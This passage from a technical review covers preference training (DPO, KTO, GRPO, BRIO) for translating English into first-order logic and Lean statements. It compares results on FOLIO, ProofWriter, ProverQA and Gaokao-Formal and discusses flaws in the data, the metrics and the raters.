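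DPO was much less reliable. It helped Phi and Qwen but lowered Llama's score by three points and Gemma's by fifteen. Gemma's score fell because its syntax error rate rose from 15% to 44%. Among the Gemma translations that Prover9 could run, the share with the right verdict rose slightly, from 59% to 62%, although those may have been the easier stories. We would expect this kind of damage when DPO lowers the probability of both chosen and rejected answers, since a single misplaced bracket makes a whole translation useless.

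Syntax errors also explain why the best model, Qwen trained with KTO, beat GPT-4. With eight worked examples, GPT-4 got 64.0% of verdicts right, six points below Qwen, and 12.9% of its translations had syntax errors. Among the translations that ran, both models were right 73.5% of the time. Preference training helped Qwen match GPT-4 in logic and more reliably write formulas that Prover9 accepts.

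Vishwanadha and colleagues sorted the remaining errors by hand and found a similar pattern. They compared the KTO-trained Llama and Phi models with GPT-3.5 in LINC, an earlier translation system. Syntax errors fell from 36 with GPT-3.5 to 14 with each trained model, but mistakes about information stated in the text rose from 13 to 15 with Llama and 20 with Phi. Both trained models still used different predicates for the same idea, though Llama did so less often. GPT-3.5 correctly translated a sentence of the form "if Rock is neither a fly nor a bird, then …", but both trained models negated the whole conditional instead of its first half.

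### Results on other datasets

FOLIO's validation stories resemble its training stories, so testing on them cannot show whether the models learned to translate in general. Vishwanadha and colleagues also tested the models on 360 ProofWriter questions, without further training. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for these models and for the untrained models when given two and four worked examples from FOLIO.

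| Model | Untrained, 2 examples | Untrained, 4 examples | SFT | SFT + DPO | SFT + KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 10.56 | 11.11 | 46.78 | 39.97 | 48.86 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini (4B) | 30.56 | 18.89 | 61.11 | 55.00 | 65.28 |
| Llama-3 8B | 59.17 | 25.83 | 46.14 | 45.31 | 48.58 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 87.22 | 89.72 | 88.89 | 88.80 | 91.30 |

Trained Qwen scored 91.30%, about six questions better than the untrained model's 89.72%. Untrained Llama, given two examples, outscored every trained version by at least ten points. Only Gemma and Phi clearly benefited from training, and most of their improvement came from SFT. The untrained scores also depend heavily on the prompt. Two extra examples cut Llama's score by more than half, so comparing a trained model with an untrained one under a single prompt can make training look much better or worse than it is.

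On PrOntoQA, a synthetic dataset whose conclusions are all either true or false, training did more harm. Llama fell from 83.4% with two examples and no training to 47.4% after SFT and KTO. Qwen fell from 97.4% to 81.1% with SFT, and DPO and KTO raised it only to 92.6% and 91.2%. Gemma and Phi improved again, and Phi rose from 66.0% to 89.0% with KTO.

A fourth dataset, ProverQA, divides its questions by the length of the reasoning. The hardest need six to nine steps, and on these KTO made the three smaller models worse than SFT alone:

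| Model | SFT | SFT + DPO | SFT + KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 23.7 | 1.0 | 14.3 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini (4B) | 32.4 | 33.1 | 28.5 |
| Llama-3 8B | 24.1 | 7.4 | 14.5 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 42.8 | 45.4 | 47.0 |

After DPO, 97% of Gemma's translations of these questions had syntax errors. In their survey, *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) summarise the work of Vishwanadha and colleagues as showing that SFT followed by KTO beats both SFT alone and SFT followed by DPO. This is true on FOLIO and ProofWriter, but on the hard ProverQA questions it holds only for Qwen.

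### Ranking formulas by the proofs they complete

One way to get matching predicates is to translate the whole story at once. In *Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations in Natural Language Entailment*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead translated single sentences and used the training signal to make the predicates match across formulas.

Lee and colleagues worked with ordinary inferences, where a reader would accept the conclusion as most likely true even if it does not strictly follow from the premises. Two of their datasets consist of science facts, and the third, e-SNLI, adds written explanations to pairs of everyday sentences. None of the datasets has reference formulas. The team measured success by the entailment-preserving rate (EPR), the share of examples in which the theorem prover Vampire can derive the conclusion or, for contradictions, its negation from the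 translated premises.

A proof depends on the formulas for several sentences, but the model translates one sentence at a time, so each formula needs its own score. The model generates 16 candidate formulas for each sentence. An example with two premises and a conclusion therefore has 16³ = 4,096 combinations, and the theorem prover Vampire finds the ones that give a proof. A candidate's score is the number of successful combinations that include it, summed over all examples containing the sentence. A candidate with a syntax error scores −1.

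Suppose a premise about volcanoes has one candidate translation that uses AshCloud(x) and another that uses Ash(x). If most candidates for the other sentences use AshCloud, the first will appear in many more proofs and score higher, even though both may be reasonable translations.

Contradictory premises can prove anything, so two extra checks exclude proofs that succeed for the wrong reasons. The proof must use every premise, and the conclusion may contain only predicates and constants that appear in the premises.

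Training then uses a ranking loss called BRIO, which other researchers had designed for summarisation. With the candidates numbered from the highest score to the lowest, the loss is

Σ max(0, p(yⱼ) − p(yᵢ) + Δ · (j − i)), summed over all i < j,

where p is the average log-probability per token and Δ is 0.01. Each candidate should therefore be more probable than those ranked below it, by a margin that grows with the distance in rank. The best candidate has to lead the third by 0.02 per token. For formulas of 30 tokens, that makes it about 1.8 times as likely. Once the margin is large enough, the pair adds nothing to the loss. BRIO therefore has a finite target, as IPO does, but no reference model. Lee and colleagues added an SFT term so that the model would not lose its ability to write formulas.

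They applied this to T5-base, a small model with 220 million parameters, after first training it on LogicLLaMA's sentence pairs. In each of five rounds, the current model generated new candidates, Vampire scored them, and training continued on the results, so the data stayed on-policy. The table shows EPR, which uses only the model's most probable formula for each sentence, and EPR@16, which counts an example as solved if any combination of the 16 candidates works.

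| | EntailmentBank | eQASC | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPR, T5 before ranking | 5.6 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| EPR, T5 after five rounds | 7.4 | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| EPR, GPT-4o | 2.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| EPR@16, T5 before ranking | 15.4 | 12.5 | 3.4 |
| EPR@16, T5 after five rounds | 32.8 | 33.1 | 36.1 |
| EPR@16, GPT-4o | 13.2 | 11.4 | 8.3 |

T5's lead over GPT-4o is less surprising given that GPT-4o had to translate each sentence separately with a general prompt, so it could not match its predicates across an example. T5 had five rounds of training on matching predicates this way. Comparing T5 before and after training is more useful. EPR@16 more than doubled on every dataset, but EPR rose by only two to four points, and over 90% of the inferences still failed with the model's first choices.

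Better ranking could close much of that gap. Lee and colleagues calculated that picking the best of the 16 candidates for each sentence, and using it in every example, would raise EPR on EntailmentBank from 7.4% to 31.1%. T5 was already writing formulas that worked together, but it usually gave a higher probability to others.

The predicates became more consistent. Before the ranking rounds, T5 wrote CausesCycles with two arguments ten times and with three arguments four times. Afterwards it always used two. The average number of different predicate names per sentence also fell. Fewer names can also mean that the model is using one name for different meanings, which this reward would not penalise because it counts only successful proofs. Lee and colleagues note that their data lack pairs of sentences with small but important differences in meaning. A model trained on any one of the datasets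 also improved on the other two.

### How well do untrained models translate now?

GPT-4 was the strongest competitor in the tests by Vishwanadha and colleagues, but newer general models are much better. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* tested four of them without special training or worked examples. Each model received a sentence and a list of predicates and names with their meanings. The solver Z3 then checked whether the model's formula was logically equivalent to the reference, which is a stricter test than comparing verdicts. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, got 80% right on FOLIO sentences and 94% on exercises from a logic textbook. GPT-4o-mini and two Qwen3 models scored between 72% and 74% on FOLIO and about 85% on the exercises.

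Some of the apparent failures on FOLIO were errors in the dataset. In 302 cases, both OpenAI models gave answers that differed from the reference every time, and in 93 of these the reference was wrong. For "Some musicians love music", FOLIO gives ∃x (Musician(x) → Love(x, music)), which is true if anything that is not a musician exists. o3-mini correctly used ∧ instead of →.

*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* reports a higher error rate, with faulty formulas in 42.5% of FOLIO's validation entries. An entry can be a whole story of about six sentences, and a single bad formula makes it faulty. When the researchers corrected the reference formulas and their lists of predicates, the score of Gemma 4 31B, a 2026 open-weights model, rose from 50.9% to 74.2%. On entries without ambiguous English, it reached 82.7%. Such errors harm any training that uses FOLIO's formulas as correct answers, including training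 on the pairs of López-Ponce and Bel-Enguix. The pairs of Vishwanadha and colleagues depend instead on FOLIO's labels, which are more reliable.

These models had one big advantage, because someone else had chosen the predicates. Brunello and colleagues divide the translation task into two parts: choosing the vocabulary, and writing the formula with it. The choice matters even for a simple sentence such as "Every student passed some exam". A translator could write

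∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x, y))) or ∀x (Student(x) → PassedSomeExam(x)).

Both are correct, but the second is useless if the next sentence is about a particular exam. According to their survey, reasoning models are now strong at writing formulas with a given vocabulary, but no work directly measures how well a model chooses the vocabulary itself.

Valid syntax no longer requires special training either. In *NL2Logic*, Putra, Basuki and colleagues (2026) had models without such training break each sentence into its logical parts, and an ordinary program then assembled the formula. With most models, over 90% of the formulas for FOLIO sentences were syntactically valid. But the system handles one sentence at a time, and its verdicts on FOLIO were right only 26% to 40% of the time, while guessing among the three labels would be right about 33% of the time. Qwen-2.5 14B scored 37%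 in this system but 61% in tests by Vishwanadha and colleagues, where it translated whole stories from a prompt with two examples. The comparison is rough because the studies used different solvers and not exactly the same stories, but it suggests that valid syntax is of little use if the formulas don't fit together.

Preference training is therefore needed less than it was in 2023. Its clearest benefit on FOLIO was fewer syntax errors, which software can now largely prevent, and the best general models write individual formulas well without preference training. Brunello and colleagues still see a use for training small models on a particular kind of text, because they can match larger models on that text and cost less to run. That was also the original argument for LogicLLaMA, and it applies wherever the text is private or there is a lot of it to translate.

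The choice of vocabulary is the less explored opportunity, and the survey found almost no training methods aimed at it. Lee and colleagues show that a solver can provide a training signal for it, but they tried this only on a model with 220 million parameters. The obvious next experiment is to apply the same kind of score to a current model that translates whole documents.

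## How can training reward a formula that means what the text says?

A filter that compares verdicts can accept a wrong translation, as it did with the SAT story. The word "or" can cause the same problem. Vishwanadha and colleagues found an example in a story about James, a student who is either enrolled in a database course or working a part-time university job.

### Right verdicts from wrong formulas

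FOLIO's reference formula makes this "or" exclusive: James does one or the other, but not both. With D for the course and P for the job, it is

(D ∧ ¬P) ∨ (¬D ∧ P).

Both a trained Phi model and GPT-3.5 wrote D ∨ P, which is inclusive, so it also allows James to do both. Whether this changes the verdict depends on the other premises. Suppose the conclusion is that James has the job:

| Added premise | Exclusive "or" | Inclusive "or" |
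|---|---|---|
| James does not take the course (¬D) | True | True |
| James takes the course (D) | False | Uncertain |

If James does not take the course, either formula is true only if he has the job. If he does take it, the exclusive formula is true only if he does not have the job, but the inclusive one is true either way. A story with the ¬D premise would therefore hide the mistake, and the inclusive formula would pass the filter, enter the SFT data and perhaps become the chosen answer in a preference pair.

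To see how often this happens, Vishwanadha and colleagues read translations that had correctly produced the verdict True. They found "either … or" mistakes in 6 of 48 from Phi after KTO, 5 of 35 from Phi after SFT alone, and 2 of 34 from GPT-3.5. Most of the others matched the reference or differed only in how much detail they put into each predicate. This is fairly reassuring, but the sample comes from the cases where the filter works best, because a True verdict requires a proof and a broken translation seldom produces one by accident.

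They also translated the formulas back into English by machine and measured their similarity to the original text. Llama's formulas scored 89.1% and GPT-3.5's 89.2%. The measure compares embeddings, numerical summaries of a text, and would probably give "A or B" almost the same score as "either A or B but not both".

### Why Uncertain is easy to get

Vishwanadha and colleagues write that a broken translation can lead to the answer Uncertain when the model uses different predicates for the same idea, or when it gets one formula wrong and breaks the chain of reasoning. They call accuracy on Uncertain stories "highly unreliable".

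Their four-example prompt for testing untrained models contains a mistake of this kind. One premise is that everyone once sentenced for theft spent time in prison, which should be translated as ∀x (Thief(x) → Prison(x)), but the prompt gives ∀x (Prison(x) → BadRecord(x)), the translation of the next premise. The story's conclusion, that a certain man contributes to the country, is Uncertain with either formula, so a solver would not expose the error.

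This would explain why Uncertain examples make up 52% of the SFT data but only 33% of FOLIO. If they had passed the filter at the same rate as the other examples, there would be about 4,000 instead of 8,792. The surplus of about 4,800, or 28% of the SFT data, may be mostly translations whose formulas do not fit together.

That is an inference from the counts. Uncertain stories could be easier to translate, and the manual check covered only True ones. But skill alone is unlikely to explain why about 89% of the translations of Uncertain stories passed, because one of the models that wrote them, Llama-3 8B, got only half of the verdicts right on FOLIO's validation set.

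The problem also affects preference pairs. For an Uncertain story, the rejected translation either fails to run or proves something it should not, while the chosen one may prove nothing only because its names don't match. Training on such a pair favours disconnected formulas, which are useless to a solver. FOLIO has about three conclusions for each set of premises, so a stricter filter could require one translation of the premises to give the right verdict for all of them, at least one of which is labelled True or False.

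### Rewarding meaning and proof in Lean

Mathematical problems usually come without a reference formalisation to compare with. Lean can compile a theorem statement with the placeholder "sorry" instead of a proof. Successful compilation shows that the statement is well formed, but not that it matches the original problem.

*Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) discusses a problem about a sequence a₁, a₂ and so on, where Sₙ is the sum of the first n terms. The task is to prove that if 2Sₙ/n + n = 2aₙ + 1, then the sequence is arithmetic, meaning that each term exceeds the previous one by the same amount. Kimina-Autoformalizer, a 7-billion-parameter model that translates mathematics into Lean, made two mistakes on it. One translation assumed the conclusion, which makes the proof immediate. Another started the sum from a₀ instead of a₁, which makes the statement impossible to prove.

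Yu and colleagues trained this model further in two stages. The first used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores each sampled answer against the average of its group. The model wrote 14 statements for each problem. A statement earned one point if Lean accepted it and another if a language model judged its meaning "Appropriate". Because the points were added together, a well-formed statement with the wrong meaning earned as much as a faithful one with a syntax error.

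The second stage used DPO. The model wrote several statements for each problem, and those that passed both checks went to a theorem prover. A statement became a chosen answer if the prover found a proof and a rejected one if it did not.

Yu and colleagues built an evaluator called LeanScorer to measure the results. A language model lists the problem's conditions and conclusions, then rates how well the Lean statement expresses each one. A single major inconsistency gives a score of zero. In a comparison with human labels, 94% of the statements LeanScorer accepted were correct, and it accepted 89% of the correct ones. A simpler judge that gives one overall answer, like the judge in the GRPO reward, accepted every correct statement, but 27% of those it accepted were wrong.

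The table shows the percentage of problems for which the model's first attempt compiled and the percentage for which it also passed LeanScorer. Gaokao-Formal is a set of 488 proof problems from China's university entrance examination.

| Model | MiniF2F: compiles | MiniF2F: also passes LeanScorer | Gaokao: compiles | Gaokao: also passes LeanScorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Autoformalizer | 83 | 61 | 50 | 21 |
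| After GRPO | 92 | 69 | 88 | 45 |
| After GRPO and DPO | 99 | 79 | 93 | 50 |

GRPO more than doubled the success rate on Gaokao-Formal, and DPO then added five percentage points there and ten on MiniF2F. Much of this improvement came from better syntax, since among the Gaokao statements that compiled, the share that passed LeanScorer rose only from 42% to 51% with GRPO and to 54% with DPO. When the model had six attempts at each problem, DPO added only one point on MiniF2F and four on Gaokao-Formal, so it seems mainly to have made the model more likely to write good statements that it could already produce. No run used DPO alone, so these results don't show whether it needs GRPO first.

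Better statements also led to more proofs. With 32 attempts per problem, the team's own prover solved 11.7% of the Gaokao problems using Kimina's statements, 15.6% using the GRPO model's statements, and 18.0% using statements generated after DPO. With three other provers, DPO added 0.4 to 2.2 percentage points.

### Does rewarding proofs favour easy statements?

A preference for provable statements penalises mistakes like the wrong sum, but it rewards a statement that assumes its own conclusion. What DPO learns therefore depends on whether the prover can solve the original problem:

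| Translation | Problem within the prover's reach | Problem too hard for the prover |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | chosen | rejected |
| Assumes its own conclusion | chosen | chosen |
| Impossible to prove because of a mistake | rejected | rejected |

When a problem is too hard for the prover, a faithful statement can only be the rejected answer, so any chosen answer must be a mistranslation that passed the check on meaning. Using only problems that the prover can solve from a trusted statement would avoid these reversed pairs, because a faithful statement of such a problem is never rejected.

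The results of Yu and colleagues give some reason for concern, because all four provers solved more Gaokao problems from the final model's statements than from those written by human experts. The team's own prover solved 18.0% from the model's statements and 13.7% from the experts'. On MiniF2F, every prover did at least as well with the human statements. Yu and colleagues suggest that the Gaokao experts spelled out every detail, such as the domain of each function, in a style that was rare in the provers' training data. They also accept that errors by LeanScorer may contribute, and a rough calculation shows that these could matter a great deal. With six attempts, the final model had an accepted statement for 71% of the problems, or about 346. If 6% of those are wrong, that is about 21 problems, the same number as the model's lead over the experts with the team's own prover.

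DPO cannot be the only cause, because three of the four provers already did better with the GRPO model's statements than with the human ones. The rise in LeanScorer's pass rate after DPO is also evidence against a general drift towards wrong statements. But LeanScorer sometimes accepted statements whose goal was "True", with the real conclusion moved into the assumptions. Yu and colleagues excluded these from the proof results, but they describe no such filter for the DPO pairs. A filter could catch the crudest cases by discarding every statement that Lean's "assumption" or "trivial" tactic proves on its own. The first proves any goal that is already among the hypotheses, and the second proves the goal True.

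Other empty statements are harder to detect. *SAGE* (Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues, 2026) discusses problems that ask for an answer, such as "Find all x with property P". A translator that doesn't know the answer can write that there exists a set containing exactly the solutions. The prover can then give "all x with property P" as the set and finish without solving the problem. Otherwise, the translator has to guess the answer. When Hirtz and colleagues had a model translate competition problems in a single step, about 73% of its statements contained an answer that the problem had not supplied. Of those they checked against the solutions, 46% were wrong. Rewarding proofs would discourage wrong guesses but favour empty statements.

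### Comparing a formula with the grammar of its sentence

Three teams published methods in 2026 that check meaning more directly. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) does so without relying on a language model's judgement. It parses each sentence with the English Resource Grammar, a large hand-written grammar, and a program turns every reading it can handle into a formula. For example, "Every student saw a teacher" has one reading in which the students may have seen different teachers and another in which they all saw the same one. The solver Z3 then checks whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of the readings. If it is, the system certifies the formula. It rejects a formula only after a complete search has found no match, and otherwise it abstains.

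A certificate guarantees that the formula matches a grammatically possible reading, which may not be the one the writer intended. On 3,000 translations of artificial sentences, many of them long, Clark and Katz found ten wrong acceptances and no wrong rejections. On PrOntoQA, they found 42 wrong acceptances among 12,682 translations. In all 42, the formula for a sentence of the form "As are not B" meant that not every A is a B, although a reader would take the sentence to mean that no A is a B.

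Language models did much worse as judges. Given 2,000 formulas for the artificial sentences, half of them with one deliberate error, the best judge, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but also half of the wrong ones. The other two judges were also small, so the result is weak evidence about the best current models. Translating formulas into English and back into logic was no better as a test. With three models voting, it accepted under 1% of the correct formulas.

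FOL-Proof trades coverage for accuracy. It abstained on 22% of ProofWriter's own reference formulas. When Clark and Katz required a certificate for every sentence in a problem, the system answered only 25.5% of ProofWriter questions, though all of its answers were correct. The method handles simple, regular English, and each benchmark needs its own rules for naming predicates. The tests do not include FOLIO, whose prose is freer.

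Within those limits, FOL-Proof could label preference pairs almost perfectly and could also supply the chosen answers. In one experiment, a model had three attempts to repair each of 500 rejected formulas. It succeeded in 4.8% of cases when told only that the formula was wrong, and in 62.6% when shown the closest permitted formulas. Each repair, paired with the original mistake, would make a preference pair. But a trained translator is of little use wherever the grammar can produce the right formula. The pairs would be valuable only if a model trained on simple sentences also improved on text that the grammar cannot handle, and Clark and Katz did not train such a model.

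### Language models as raters

SAGE uses a language model to rate meaning, so it can handle any text. The rater compares a Lean statement with the original problem and looks for missing, wrong or added parts. Another model then revises the statement using these criticisms and Lean's error messages. On two existing labelled datasets, the rater was right 85.7% and 88.8% of the time. On 45 drafts that Hirtz and colleagues selected to include many hidden flaws, it agreed with human experts 71.1% of the time.

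One of their comparisons is a warning for anyone who wants to use such a rater as a reward. The table shows the percentage of statements that compiled and passed each judge, when the translator also had the solution to the problem:

| Feedback during revision | SAGE's own rater | Outside judge |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's errors only | 74.7 | 75.0 |
| Lean's errors and the rater's criticisms | 93.7 | 77.3 |

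Revising statements to satisfy the rater raised the rater's pass rate by 19 points, but the outside judge's by only 2.3. The outside judge required four favourable votes out of four, but it applied this strict standard both before and after revision, so most of the apparent improvement was specific to the rater. Training would exploit the rater's weaknesses much more, so it would need a separate judge to measure progress.

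Hirtz and colleagues also used a stronger test that requires a human-written Lean statement of the same problem. A language model tried to prove in Lean that the two versions imply each other. It succeeded for 70 of the 91 statements that had already passed the outside judge. The test also exposed eight faulty or unfinished human versions and one clear error by SAGE, while 11 cases remained unresolved. A language model still had to inspect the proofs, because any two true theorems imply each other, and proving each one separately doesn't show that they mean the same thing.

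In research mathematics, the meaning of a theorem may be spread over many definitions. *MechAlign* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that collects the definitions a Lean theorem depends on and gives them to a language model for review. In one OpenAI project, the manuscript states that a two-dimensional shape exists, but the Lean theorem does not require the shape to be two-dimensional. OpenAI's notes acknowledge the omission, yet its model Astra reported a match when it had access to the whole project. The tool narrowed the relevant material from 4,550 declarations to 24, which made the gap easier to find. Shen and colleagues reviewed 201 theorems, but human experts have not yet checked the resulting labels, so there are no error rates and it is too early to use the labels for training.

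A rater like SAGE's could label preference pairs now, but the labels would be quite noisy. Suppose that half of all drafts are faithful, and that the rater is right 88.8% of the time on both faithful and unfaithful drafts, with independent errors. If it accepts one draft and rejects another, the pair has a 79% chance of being correct, a 20% chance of being a tie (both drafts faithful or both unfaithful), and a 1% chance of being reversed. At 71.1% accuracy, these chances are 51%, 41% and 8%. The lower accuracy may be more relevant because it comes from drafts with hidden flaws, and preference training has most to gain from using such near misses as rejected answers.

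## Can preference training teach a model to draw the conclusion itself, without a solver?

The methods described so far leave the deduction to a solver or proof assistant. López-Ponce and Bel-Enguix used DPO to train small models to do the whole job without a solver: translate the premises into first-order logic, infer a conclusion as a formula, and translate that formula back into English. The training made almost no measurable difference to the first two steps. Preference pairs have worked much better on logic problems in plain language, likely in part because those pairs contrast a model's right answers with its wrong ones.

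### Three steps and their preference pairs

For the Lewandowski story, the first step should produce the four formulas, the second SoccerPlayer(robertLewandowski), and the third "Robert Lewandowski is a soccer player". Each step has its own preference pairs, in which FOLIO's human-written answer is chosen and the model's own answer is rejected. No checker verifies either answer.

Each step supplies at most 1,000 pairs, and the second and third steps use only conclusions labelled True. López-Ponce and Bel-Enguix thought this was too little data to train a separate model for each step, so they trained each model once on all three sets mixed together. They did not run SFT first, although the *TRL documentation*, Hugging Face's guide to the library they used, recommends it before DPO.

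The study trained two base models, which had only learned to continue text, and three chat-tuned models, which had already been through instruction training. The table gives each score before and after DPO. The first two columns use LogicSim, a measure the study introduces, and the third uses embeddings to estimate how similar in meaning the model's sentence is to FOLIO's.

| Model | Translation | Inference | Back to English |
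|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 20.7 → 20.4 | 45.9 → 47.0 | 0.22 → 0.38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (base) | 23.1 → 24.4 | 48.8 → 47.5 | 0.21 → 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (chat) | 22.9 → 22.8 | 59.8 → 58.5 | 0.33 → 0.32 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (chat) | 25.6 → 25.8 | 53.6 → 56.6 | 0.39 → 0.43 |
| Gemma-3-1B (chat) | 30.8 → 29.1 | 47.9 → 46.7 | 0.27 → 0.23 |

### Is a high LogicSim score good or bad?

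LogicSim compares a model's formulas with FOLIO's by adding five numbers. Four are differences: in the number of premises, distinct predicates, predicate occurrences and logical operators. The fifth is the overlap between the two sets of predicates, meaning the number they share divided by the number that occur in either. A good answer has small differences but a large overlap, so the sum can't rank answers consistently. Here is the total, before normalisation, for three possible translations of the Lewandowski story:

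| Translation | Differences | Overlap | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of FOLIO's formulas | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The same formulas with all four predicates renamed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first premise | 14 | 0.25 | 14.25 |

The formula gives the perfect answer a score between those of an equally good answer and a very poor one. It also doesn't account for the order of the parts, so "all soccer players are strikers" scores the same as "all strikers are soccer players".

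The differences are usually much larger than the overlap, which suggests that lower scores are better. This fits López-Ponce and Bel-Enguix's claim that the models do best at translation, where the scores are lowest. But they also write that chat-tuned models surpass the base models throughout, and on LogicSim the chat-tuned Llama models score higher than their base versions. Their unspecified normalisation might reverse the direction, so it remains unclear whether lower or higher scores are better.

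Preference training barely changed the average scores across the five models. Translation fell by 0.1 and inference rose by 0.1. Individual models' scores rose or fell by at most three points. After reading the outputs, López-Ponce and Bel-Enguix concluded that most of the inferences were poor.

A solver could have measured the inference step directly by using FOLIO's formulas for the premises to test whether the model's conclusion follows from them. A simple comparison could then have excluded conclusions that only repeat a premise. The study doesn't report such a measurement, so we can't tell from it how often any of the models reasoned correctly, before or after training.

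### Base models and chat-tuned models

The clearest improvement is in the third step, where the larger base model, Llama-3.1-8B, rose from 0.22 to 0.38. The other base model gained 0.06, and the three chat-tuned models changed by −0.01, +0.04 and −0.04. This training therefore brought Llama-3.1-8B to about the level that the chat-tuned Llama models had reached without it.

Better formatting may account for much of this. López-Ponce and Bel-Enguix report that the untrained base models ran premises together and soon degenerated into nonsense. After training, the models separated the premises and explained their predicates. They also copied the layout of the single worked example in the prompt, including the three colons between a formula and its explanation, whether or not the logic was right. Chat-tuned models could already follow a layout, so they had less to gain, but they tended to leave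 out details. For example, they shortened RankedHighlyBy(x, womensTennisAssociation) to RankedHigh(x) and named the association in an English comment.

The table shows little change in either direction in the performance of chat-tuned models after logic training, although López-Ponce and Bel-Enguix conclude that it "falters". Two base models are also too few to establish a general difference. Earlier chat training does not rule out later gains, since the most successful experiment on reading problems, described below, also started from a chat-tuned Llama model.

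### Four translations of the Lewandowski story

The study prints translations of the story by four of the trained models. None is correct:

- **Llama-3.1-8B** leaves out the premise that Lewandowski is a striker. For the premise that he left Bayern it writes RobertLewandowski(Left), which makes the man a property and leaving an individual.
- **Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct** reverses the second premise: SoccerPlayer(robert_lewandowski) → Striker(robert_lewandowski).
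- **Llama-3.2-3B** writes IsLeft(bayern, robert), so that Bayern leaves Robert. Its last formula says that he either plays for Bayern or doesn't, which is true of everyone.
- **Gemma-3-1B** writes only three facts about Lewandowski and has no formula for what happens when a player leaves a team.

Running the deductions by hand shows how these mistakes affect the verdicts. The table assumes that each conclusion uses the model's own predicate names and that formulas without a quantifier apply to everyone.

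| Translation by | "He is a soccer player" | "He plays for Bayern" |
|---|---|---|
| FOLIO's original formulas | True | False |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Uncertain | False |
| Llama-3.2-3B | True | Uncertain |
| Gemma-3-1B | True | Uncertain |

The two True verdicts are accidental, because both models replaced the rule that strikers are soccer players with the statement that Lewandowski is one, which put the conclusion among the premises. López-Ponce and Bel-Enguix note that models generally had trouble with the fourth premise because it needs two variables, one for the player and one for the team. The four examples alone show what the trained models could not do, but not whether DPO made them better or worse.

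### What these pairs teach

The chosen and rejected answers in this study differ in who wrote them, and DPO can lower its loss by learning to recognise the source. Length alone would be enough to tell them apart, since FOLIO's conclusions average 28 characters, whereas even the trained models wrote between 736 and 870 characters at the inference step. Suppose a rejected answer has 150 tokens, the limit the study lists for generated answers, and β is 0.1. Making each of those tokens 6% less likely cuts the loss on the pair by about half, even if the chosen answer's probability doesn't change. The model can do this without learning any logic, although the length of the trained models' answers suggests that they did not fully learn to be brief either.

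Some of the rejected answers may also be correct. The model has to produce a conclusion from the premises, but a set of premises usually has several. FOLIO's formulas entail both ¬PlaysFor(robertLewandowski, bayernMunchen) and SoccerPlayer(robertLewandowski). A model that wrote the first would have made a valid inference, but training would mark it as the rejected answer. Using only True conclusions also leaves out cases where the right response is that a statement does not follow.

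López-Ponce and Bel-Enguix intended numerical scores to soften such judgements. Every chosen answer starts at 8 and every rejected one at 4, and each score moves by up to half a point depending on how similar the two answers are. They expected these scores to affect how much the model is updated. But the standard DPO loss has no term for them, and Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the current guide to the same library, describes a data format with no field for them. Unless the study modified the loss, which it doesn't mention doing, near misses and nonsense both counted simply as rejected answers. The more varied scores that the study suggests for future work would then have no effect either.

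A simpler reason why so little changed may be the study's settings for LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. LoRA multiplies the add-on by α/r, where r is its size and α is a setting. The study lists α as 0.32 and r as 8, which gives a factor of 0.04. The 0.32 could be a misprint for 32, a common choice that would give a factor of 4. If 0.32 is correct, the add-on had only a hundredth of that strength, and the experiment was a weak test of DPO.

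### Logic problems in plain language

Much of the other research on training models to reason without a solver does not use formulas. Two of its main benchmarks, LogiQA and ReClor, consist of multiple-choice questions about short texts. According to *Mind the Gap* (2025), LogiQA comes from China's civil service examination and ReClor from graduate entrance tests such as the LSAT and GMAT. The model reasons in English and picks an option, and a program only has to compare its choice with the answer key.

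Jiao, Qin and colleagues (2024) ran an early and unusually complete experiment on these questions in *Learning Planning-based Reasoning via Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing*. They first trained Llama-2-7B-chat with SFT to imitate step-by-step solutions from larger models. Then they sampled many solutions from the trained model and paired those that reached the right option with those that did not. Because both solutions in a pair came from the same model, they had the same style, which removes the main problem with the FOLIO pairs.

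A right option can still follow from bad reasoning, so they also scored the steps. Starting from a partial solution, the model finished it several times, and the number of right answers gave the value of the last step. This is close to the way Shi and colleagues score tactics in a proof. A second model learned to predict these values, and multiplying its predictions along a solution gave a score for the whole. Jiao and colleagues could then pair two solutions that were both right, if one had a clearly higher score. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training on LogiQA questions:

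| Training | LogiQA | ReClor |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on larger models' solutions | 45.5 | 53.4 |
| SFT on the model's own correct solutions | 47.8 | 52.3 |
| IPO | 44.5 | 54.1 |
| DPO, right against wrong | 53.1 | 60.4 |
| DPO with step scores | 55.5 | 61.7 |
| Second round of DPO with step scores | 57.3 | 61.8 |

The second row is the most useful comparison, because that model was also trained on its own correct solutions but not on the wrong ones. DPO beat it by 5.3 points on LogiQA and 8.1 on ReClor, which is good evidence that the model learned from the rejected answers. It improved on ReClor without training on any ReClor questions. IPO did badly, even though its finite target suits a right-or-wrong checker in theory. GRPO with the same step scores matched the last row but took over 40 hours, compared with under 16 for DPO.

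Step scores added only one or two points of accuracy, but they seem to have improved the reasoning. Jiao and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the two DPO models' solutions to 261 questions that both had answered correctly. It rated the solution from the model with step scores better overall in about 68% of cases. Brevity explains part of that result, since GPT-4 rated nearly 60% of these solutions more concise.

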